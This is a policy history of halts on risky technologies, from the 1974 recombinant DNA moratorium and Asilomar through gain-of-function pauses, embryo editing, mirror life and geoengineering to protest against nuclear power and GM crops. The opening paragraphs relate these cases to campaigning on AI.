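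Legislators and campaign groups have limited time and money, so protecting children and limiting frontier AI could compete for their attention even if the two causes don't compete in public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave this open. State legislatures have not had to choose so far. According to the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), states are moving to protect children from chatbots and pressing developers to prevent a catastrophe. There is little direct evidence on whether people who join a campaign over children go on to support limits on frontier AI, because the polls question people only once.

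AI companies have an interest in keeping attention on children, since rules about minors cost them much less than limits on the models they can build. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped their rival ballot measures on children's chatbots and backed a joint one, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports. Two months later EPIC and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Even with the stronger protections these groups wanted, OpenAI could have kept training more capable models.

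## When has research been halted before the technology was in use?

Governments restricted social media only after most teenagers were using it. Biologists have several times tried to halt research much earlier, when a technique existed in a few laboratories or nowhere at all. The best-known attempt is the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Scientists have since tried something similar with dangerous viruses, edited embryos and mirror-image bacteria, with mixed results. Two outdoor solar geoengineering experiments were also cancelled before they began.

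### The letter of July 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was joining genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put such genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg saw no real danger at first. But he consulted other scientists and put off the experiment. Berg wrote in a 2008 *Nature* essay that he chose to wait until he could be sure there was no risk.

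By 1973 the work had become much easier because Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had used an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different sources stick together. When Boyer described the method at a conference that June, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Fredrickson, who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote its rules for this research, tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

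Berg's committee published its answer in July 1974. In a letter to Science, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

1. Making new plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, if they might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that those bacteria did not already have.
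2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that copies itself.

The rest of the field could carry on, although the letter urged researchers to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer, who invented the method, both signed, giving up experiments they were better placed than almost anyone to do.

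### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted the pause to end without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

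The British biologist Sydney Brenner championed biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. The conference could then permit a risky experiment, provided it used weakened organisms, instead of banning it.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts and government agencies might step in. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and the participants approved it the next day. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, raised their hands against it.

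The published version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, rests on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It set out four levels:

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
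| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Giving a very dangerous human pathogen resistance to another antibiotic | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, bacteria proven to grow only in the laboratory |

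Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The organisers expected to revise the whole scheme as they learned more.

### How the rules came and went

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference, and the full guidelines followed in mid-1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines gave each experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

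In 1977 a meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. At the end of 1978 the NIH began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA experiments substantially. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them.

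The fears of 1974 now look greatly exaggerated. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The early precautions can't explain most of that record, because the great majority of the experiments took place after the rules had loosened. Still, nobody could have known this in 1974, and Fredrickson argues that people should judge the conference by what its participants knew. The pause delayed research by about seven months.

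The public quarrel that followed lasted much longer and troubled Berg. Distillations recounts that when an interviewer asked him in 1977 whether he would raise the alarm again, he said raising it had been right at the time, but he didn't know what he would do if he had it to do over.

### Why the pause held

Berg says that scientists universally observed the moratorium, even though many of them objected to it. One reason was that few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them knew one another. Another was that the NIH paid for the vast majority of American work on recombinant DNA and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored its guidelines. Scientists elsewhere joined in partly through their own institutions. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in developing guidelines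 on both continents.

The pause also required little of researchers. It covered two types of experiment, and the letter had already called for a meeting to decide when to resume. Researchers who waited would lose a few months, and so would their rivals.

The scientists at Asilomar badly wanted to resume their research. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers there, recalls in Michigan Public (2025) that they "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". Cobb's report on the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), says they accepted rules because they thought the federal government would otherwise impose harsher ones. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will delay research to make it safer, but weak evidence that they will give up research they want to do.

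### What critics say Asilomar left out

The scientists decided almost everything themselves. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the conference a letter saying that biologists could not regulate this work wisely alone and that the public should take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted all recombinant DNA work in the city for three months. It appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians, which recommended stricter rules than the NIH's. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that such rules eventually helped the biotechnology industry, because companies preferred a town with settled regulations to one where a protest might shut them down. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their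 own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

Critics also complain that the conference ignored ethics and biological weapons. Berg and Singer reply that the organisers left ethics out deliberately, because they had little time and genetic engineering of people was still a distant prospect. The omission of weapons is harder to defend. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, also from 2025, Cobb says the discussion would have been better if Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, had attended.

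The most awkward omission was Stanford's patent application on the basic technique, filed in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. Cobb thinks that if this had come out before or during the conference, self-regulation would have looked like a way for scientists to get rich. The rules soon came under commercial pressure too, and Yi notes that a University of California team broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, although Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that such companies complied voluntarily.

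Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues more broadly that letting scientists govern themselves may win public acquiescence for a while but has created distrust in the long run. Berg, by contrast, thought scientists earned the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work. Both could be right about different periods. Berg did not think the model would work for newer disputes, which involve commercial interests and religious or ethical conflicts that a technical meeting can't resolve.

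### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, often to learn how it might cause a pandemic. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The pause lasted a year, and the researchers resumed work without having persuaded their critics.

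In October 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents, the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Earlier that year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. The pause stopped about 20 projects at first, but the National Institutes of Health later let about half of them continue.

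The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review risky proposals before funding them. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the next five years. The pause had lasted more than three years, far longer than the one before Asilomar, but it produced less agreement. Brenner's solution of using crippled organisms was of little use because the researchers wanted to know what would make a virus more dangerous, and they could not always learn that from a crippled one.

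It was also hard to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH questioned a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. The agency concluded that the pause did not apply, because it did not expect the altered viruses to become more dangerous to people. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that one of the altered viruses had made mice sicker than the original virus did. It also said the viruses in this work were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have caused the pandemic, whose origin is still in dispute.

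After Covid revived calls for a halt, President Donald Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025 on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis, but the deadline passed in September with no new policy. Researchers could not tell when they might resume or what they would have to show first. The 1974 pause, by contrast, came with a scheduled meeting at which scientists could end it.

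### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that a child passes the change on to later generations. The CRISPR tool made this much easier after 2012. In March 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, were among 18 experts who strongly discouraged any attempt to make babies this way. That December an international summit chaired by Baltimore declared it would be "irresponsible" to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. It said laboratory research on embryos could continue. The summit's statement was not enforceable, although many countries already had laws against heritable editing.

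In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. This was medically unnecessary because doctors can prevent a father from passing on HIV by much simpler means. Several American scientists had known about He's plans but not made them public. The biologist David Baltimore called the episode "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

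Eric Lander and colleagues, again including Berg, responded with *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019). They wanted governments to promise not to allow any such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then decide for itself, but only after giving notice and debating the matter in public. Governments made no joint promise, but a 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials.

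In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their reasons were commercial as well as ethical, because a scandal over edited babies could set back gene therapy for existing patients. Later that year the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced research on embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million and promised not to attempt a pregnancy unless it could show the technique was safe.

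Researchers have reported no births of edited children since the third child in He's experiment was born in 2019. He's prison sentence probably deterred others, but so did the risk of unintended changes to the embryo's DNA. Medical demand was also low, since couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by testing embryos instead.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who warn about such bacteria think making one is at least a decade away.

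In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in Science, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could therefore spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

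The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. They opposed even versions with built-in biological safeguards, the kind that had allowed research to resume after Asilomar. In 1976, when most scientists doubted that an escaped bacterium would do much harm, the NIH accepted a safeguard that fails once in 100 million times. The same failure rate would be far less reassuring for an organism that might multiply without natural enemies.

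The warning is based on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria, so some of its assumptions could be wrong. A mirror bacterium might struggle to find food, for example, because many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. Testing this directly would mean building the organism. The recombinant DNA scientists faced a similar difficulty, but they could start with weakened bacteria they already understood well.

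Researchers have since debated where to stop. Chemists already make mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and which could be useful as drugs. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed whether to rule out steps such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would help to produce such drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Mirror life was also among the subjects of the 27 "entreaties", or requests for consideration, that came out of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Cobb draws much the same lesson from the debate as Harris drew from social media, that people should discuss a technology before large financial interests depend on it.

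### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Two cancelled experiments partly support AI Impacts' view that opposition has held the field back.

The first test was part of SPICE, a British geoengineering research project. Its engineers planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk in October 2011 and pump water up a hose to it. The test would have released roughly two bathtubs of water, with no effect on the climate. ETC Group, which campaigns against risky technologies, organised a letter from more than 50 organisations asking for the test to be cancelled. They feared that even a harmless test would make geoengineering seem acceptable and weaken efforts to cut emissions.

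The research council that funded SPICE had already asked an independent panel to review the test, and it postponed the flight so that the team could consult the public. During the delay, a dispute arose over a patent application that two people connected with the project had filed on similar technology. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test. He cited the patent and the lack of any rules for geoengineering experiments. Protesters had helped bring about the delay but did not stop the test on their own. The project's modelling and laboratory work continued.

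Opposition played a clearer part in halting SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment led by Frank Keutsch and David Keith. They hoped to release up to about two kilograms of chalk dust 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. They planned to test the balloon and its equipment over northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them, and said the technology was too dangerous to develop. Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation refused to launch it.

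The team never found another launch site, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024. By then Keith had moved to the University of Chicago, and Keutsch said he wanted to work on other things. The project had been running late for years before the Saami Council objected, so it might have struggled anyway. Opposition was the immediate reason the 2021 flight did not happen, and one of several reasons the project ended.

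Research in the field continued after both cancellations. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

### Who could have ignored the halts?

Hardly anyone made a living from these technologies when the halts began. No customers relied on them and no large industry existed to defend them, so a pause mainly delayed researchers' work. The experiments also depended on a few funders, universities or launch sites, any of which could refuse to help.

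That kind of refusal works only on people who need the help. In 1974 many of Berg's colleagues could have gone ahead without him. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of the scientists requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up. But they would have wanted to publish their results, and their funders and colleagues would have found out.

At the time of the Asilomar conference, the Soviet Union had recently begun a covert biological weapons programme, and Cobb says that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it. So Berg's claim that everyone observed the moratorium can apply only to research done in the open.

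Researchers can also get round a halt with private money. The American pauses on gain-of-function research applied to federal funding, so a university or company could lawfully pay for the same work. When Boston University scientists combined parts of two Covid strains in 2022, the university said it had not needed the NIH's approval because it had funded the experiment itself. He Jiankui needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and widely available tools.

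Small-scale geoengineering is even cheaper. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles that it hopes to sell to governments.

A mirror bacterium would be much harder to make than any of these. It would take a large team many years, so funders could probably prevent it for now by refusing to pay for the work. But chemists will keep making mirror molecules for harmless reasons, and each advance will make the remaining steps easier for anyone who ignores the warning.

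## How did protest hold back nuclear power and genetically modified crops?

Nuclear power was already an established industry when mass protests against it began in the 1970s, and American farmers were already planting genetically modified (GM) crops when Europeans turned against them in the late 1990s. Opponents could not stop either technology by persuading a few laboratories to wait, as Berg had done, so they made reactors slower and more expensive to build and made selling GM food bad for a shop's reputation. Each campaign held its technology back for decades in some countries but achieved little in others.

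### How delay made reactors expensive

In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in south-west Germany. Police cleared them out, but within days several thousand people reoccupied the site, and they stayed for most of the year. According to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, which compares anti-nuclear campaigns in 18 wealthy countries, the protesters, the builder and the state government eventually agreed to a moratorium. The reactor was never built.

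Most protests were less successful. Police sealed off the Brokdorf site in northern Germany in 1976 before the authorities announced the building permit, and ten thousand demonstrators fought them two weeks later. Judges suspended construction at Brokdorf and three other sites in 1977, but the Brokdorf reactor still opened in 1986. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt noted in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had ever permanently revoked a reactor's licence. Kolb mentions one later exception, the Mülheim-Kärlich plant, which ran only briefly before German courts invalidated its permit.

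Opponents' lawsuits did a lot of damage to nuclear power even when they failed, because each one took time. German officials began checking every conceivable safety objection in advance to make their permits "court-proof", so permits took much longer to issue. Safety rules also became stricter during the 1970s. According to Kolb, the stricter rules doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work.

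Delay raises the cost of a reactor even if the reactor itself doesn't change, because the owner pays interest for longer before selling any electricity. Suppose a reactor needs $6 billion of labour and materials, spread evenly over the construction period, and the owner borrows at 8 percent a year. If construction takes 6 years, the total with interest is about $7.6 billion. If it takes 12 years, the total is about $9.9 billion. According to one German estimate from 1981, cited by Kolb, nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour but would have cost only 6.1 without court delays or changes in safety requirements.

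High costs led utilities to order fewer reactors, which made it harder to bring costs down because construction usually gets cheaper with practice. If each doubling of total capacity cut costs by 10 percent, three doublings would cut them by 27 percent, but an industry that stopped building would get none of these savings. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* that opposition and regulation slowed nuclear power in this way from about 1970.

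### How much did regulation raise American costs?

Histories of American nuclear costs usually divide at the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Regulators then imposed new safety requirements, even on reactors that were already half built, so workers had to tear out and redo finished work. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) provides the fullest set of cost data, covering 349 reactors in seven countries. For American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards, the median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and the median construction time was 2.2 times as long.

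These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the reactor had been built in one night. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, uses the same data to compare countries:

| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt (2010 dollars) | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s, nearly $11,000 for the most expensive later plants | 40 to 60 months in the 1960s, often 150 to 200 by the late 1970s |
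| France | Modest rises, mainly when designs changed | Typically 65 to 90 months for the standard 900-megawatt series |
| Japan | $1,300 to $2,400 for most plants started in the 1970s, $2,200 to $5,700 from the 1980s | About 48 months on average |
| South Korea | $3,500 in 1972, $1,690 in 1997, up to $2,061 for the newest | Roughly 50 to 58 months, then 72 to 79 for the newest |

Pielke concludes that policy caused the American cost increase. He thinks much of it came from changing the rules during construction, and some from buying dozens of different designs while France and South Korea built the same ones repeatedly. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, an article about the 2016 study by one of the study's co-authors, goes further and says that the dramatic escalation was "entirely associated" with the United States.

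Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) dispute this in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They say leaving out interest makes no economic sense for a technology that takes so long to build. They also calculate that France's programme cost €106 billion with interest and some omitted engineering work, compared with €73 billion in the official figures that Lovering and colleagues used. South Korea is the only country in the data where costs fell in the modern era, and its figures come from the national utility and haven't been independently audited. If costs rose almost everywhere, American regulators can't be the whole explanation. Reactors were also becoming larger and more complicated.

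American utilities had begun to give up on reactors well before the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40 percent of cancellations came before it. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, so many planned reactors were no longer needed. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites an official forecast from 1973 that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. The real share was about 20 percent, but protest and regulation don't explain the whole gap, since the forecasters had also misjudged demand.

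Korzekwa says safety oversight made American reactors ten times more expensive to build. That is close to the difference between the cheapest early plants and the most expensive later ones, so Korzekwa is attributing nearly all of the increase to regulation. The 2.8-fold rise after 1979 is better evidence of regulation's effect, because engineers can trace much of it to rework. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, which Pielke cites, found that 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. New rules add to those costs, but so do poor planning and unproductive workers.

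Regulation explains more of nuclear power's slowdown than protest does, because regulators had their own reasons to tighten the rules. A reactor had just partly melted down, and they would surely have demanded changes even without protests. Protesters probably had more effect by keeping licensing slow and politically risky while utilities were deciding whether reactors were still worth building.

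### Why France kept building and West Germany stopped

France had one of the earliest and largest anti-nuclear movements in Europe, and it failed almost completely. In July 1977 between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Malville. The march ended in a battle with the police in which one demonstrator died. The movement never fully recovered, and the government continued its nuclear programme.

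France has little coal or oil, but its greater need for nuclear power may not fully explain why its debate was so different from West Germany's. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* notes that West Germany also relied heavily on imports, for 58 percent of its energy against France's 75 percent.

Kitschelt explained the difference by each country's political system. He compared four democracies on how easily outsiders could influence policy and how well the state could carry out a policy once it had decided on one:

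| Country | Influence open to outsiders | State's power to carry out plans | What opponents mainly did | Result by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | High | Strong | Worked through parties and a referendum | Twelve reactors finished, with a promise to close them by 2010 |
| United States | High | Weak | Challenged licences at hearings and in court | Long delays and many cancellations |
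| West Germany | Low | Weak | Occupied sites and went to court | Long delays and few new projects |
| France | Low | Strong | Demonstrated and occupied sites | Programme almost unchanged |

In this account, American and German opponents of nuclear power rarely changed official policy but could obstruct it at many points, while French opponents could do neither. France had no atomic energy law, so opponents there could challenge only the procedure officials had used to issue a permit. From 1976, German law required every precaution that current science and technology allowed, and judges could argue about what that meant.

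Kitschelt's four cases fit his theory well, but four is a small number, and their classification is debatable. Kolb, for example, also counts courts, federalism and the number of parties, and on that basis ranks Germany among the most open countries. Across the 18 countries Kolb studied, openness made a difference only where reactors were already running. Disagreement among political leaders was more closely linked to success, but the size of the movement by itself was not.

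The most successful campaigns in Kolb's study were largely in small countries that had not yet built reactors. Denmark's prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls in 1976 that most people opposed nuclear power, and dropped it from the country's energy plans. Ireland shelved its only planned plant in 1980. Austria had already finished a reactor at Zwentendorf when voters rejected it in 1978, by 50.47 percent to 49.53, and it never opened. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparison, likewise concludes that neither hostile public opinion nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy.

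### Germany's phase-out, from Wyhl to 2023

The German movement won its first national victory after the clashes of 1976 and 1977. The governing parties split over nuclear power, and the federal and state governments agreed to license new reactors only if the operators had workable plans for their waste. Officials issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. Utilities finished most of the reactors they had already started but began only three more.

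In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout drifted across Europe. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) used newspaper reports to count the protests that followed in four countries. Protest surged in Germany, rose modestly in Switzerland, and barely changed in France or the Netherlands. At one bridge over the Rhine, authorities on the German side forbade children to play on the grass and people left lettuces uneaten, while French officials across the river declared very similar lettuces harmless.

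Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the difference to politics more than to radiation. German activists were already campaigning against a nuclear fuel plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. They also had allies in parliament, and that autumn the Social Democrats called for Germany to give up nuclear power within ten years.

The Social Democrats got their chance when they formed a government with the Greens in 1998. A 2002 law limited each reactor to about 32 years of operation. In 2010, Angela Merkel's conservative government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, a tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and Merkel suspended Germany's oldest reactors within days. Two weeks later, an election in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, gave the Greens their first state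 premiership. By that summer, parliament had voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

Germany missed that date by a few months because Russia had cut off most of its gas supply and the government wanted to keep the last three reactors running through the winter. They shut down on 15 April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl. The Fukushima disaster led to the final timetable, but it can't be the whole cause of the phase-out, since France kept its reactors after the same disaster. By 2011, German opponents of nuclear power had a party in parliament, an earlier phase-out law to return to, and decades of public distrust to draw on.

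### Why Europeans turned against modified crops

GM crops never caused a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. In *Go Mobilize*, a study of what protesters against AI could learn from the campaign against GM crops, Charlie Harrison (2023) distinguishes two kinds of event that can start a mass movement. A warning shot demonstrates the danger on a limited scale, as Three Mile Island did. A trigger event only has to set off public concern, and may have little to do with the technology. Harrison has joined AI protests, but he based his history on a literature review and a survey of six expert historians.

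The main trigger for the campaign against GM crops was BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers had insisted for years that beef from infected herds was safe to eat, but in March 1996 they admitted that the disease had probably infected and killed people. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it gave Europeans good reason to doubt official assurances about food. The first shipments of GM soya reached Europe the same year, and in February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece, and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

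Shoppers had little to lose by refusing GM food. The first crops tolerated weedkiller or resisted insects, which helped farmers and seed companies but made food only slightly cheaper. American exporters mixed GM soya with ordinary soya, so people could not easily avoid it. Harrison notes that genetic engineering was much more popular in medicine, where patients could see the benefit.

Campaigners also vilified the American seed company Monsanto, calling it "Monsatan" and accusing it of forcing an unwanted product on people for profit. Harrison thinks this sense of injustice moved the public more than arguments about risk did. Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998, but opposition kept growing.

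### Supermarkets as the pressure point

Friends of the Earth and other groups handed out leaflets at supermarkets and campaigned in the press. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, dropped GM ingredients from its own products in March 1998, and by the spring of 1999 other major European chains and food manufacturers had done the same.

The sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro explain in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) why the shops gave in so quickly. A few large chains controlled much of Europe's grocery trade, and they sold many products under their own names, so a scare about one product could damage the whole brand. They were also competing for customers whom BSE had made nervous. Replacing GM soya in a biscuit cost little, and once one chain had done it, any that didn't looked careless.

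Activists also pulled up experimental crops, sometimes in secret, to make trials too expensive to run. Security added £180,000 to the cost of one British wheat trial. According to Harrison, the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although companies also had less reason to test crops they could no longer sell.

Few European farmers fought for GM crops. They grew little soya, and the insect that GM maize resisted was a serious pest in only some regions, such as Spain, where farmers have planted GM maize since 1998. Livestock farmers had something to lose because they relied on imported soya for feed, but Europe never stopped importing GM feed, and supermarkets kept selling meat from animals that had eaten it.

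### Why American farmers kept planting

American farmers had already adopted GM crops by the time a comparable campaign began. More than half of American soybeans were GM by 2000. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that most GM foods needed no special approval or label, so most shoppers didn't know they were eating them. Opponents had to persuade federal agencies, which Harrison thinks gave them fewer openings than Europe's many national governments did.

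He doubts that Americans are simply less cautious by culture. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, the United States was stricter than Europe on various hazards. American opponents of GM crops also won when they could influence nervous buyers. Monsanto gave up its GM potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other large customers turned it down. In 2004 it shelved its GM wheat, partly because farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it.

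### The moratorium and its aftermath

The European Union approved no new GM crop or food between October 1998 and May 2004, because national governments could obstruct decisions made for the whole EU. Several had already banned individual GM crops that the EU had approved when, in June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. This was a de facto moratorium, since EU law still allowed companies to apply for approval.

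The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization in 2003. The WTO's panel ruled in 2006 that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay". It also found that national bans in six countries lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food is safe.

The complainants won the case, but GM cultivation in the EU remained small. The EU resumed approvals, mostly for imports, and since 2015 its members have been able to ban cultivation without giving a scientific reason. More than half have done so in all or part of their territory. In 2018 EU farmers grew only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

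The EU is loosening its rules for some gene-edited plants, which breeders produce by making small changes to a plant's own DNA. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat many of these plants much like conventionally bred ones. The agreement excludes plants edited to tolerate weedkiller and keeps the strict rules for crops that contain genes from unrelated species, so the products that Europeans rejected in the 1990s still face almost the same barriers.

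### What giving up nuclear power cost

Coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does for the same amount of electricity, so replacing a reactor with coal can lead to more deaths. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied the reactors that Germany closed after Fukushima in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They used hourly data to estimate what each power plant would have produced had the reactors kept running. Fossil fuels and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. An early version estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, and the published version estimates the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

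The closures also removed the risk of an accident. If a serious accident would cost Germany €200 billion, the closures would have to prevent one every 25 to 67 years to make up for the losses they caused. Germany had no such accident in about 60 years of nuclear power. That record is too short to rule one out, but it suggests that, on these assumptions, the phase-out did more harm than good.

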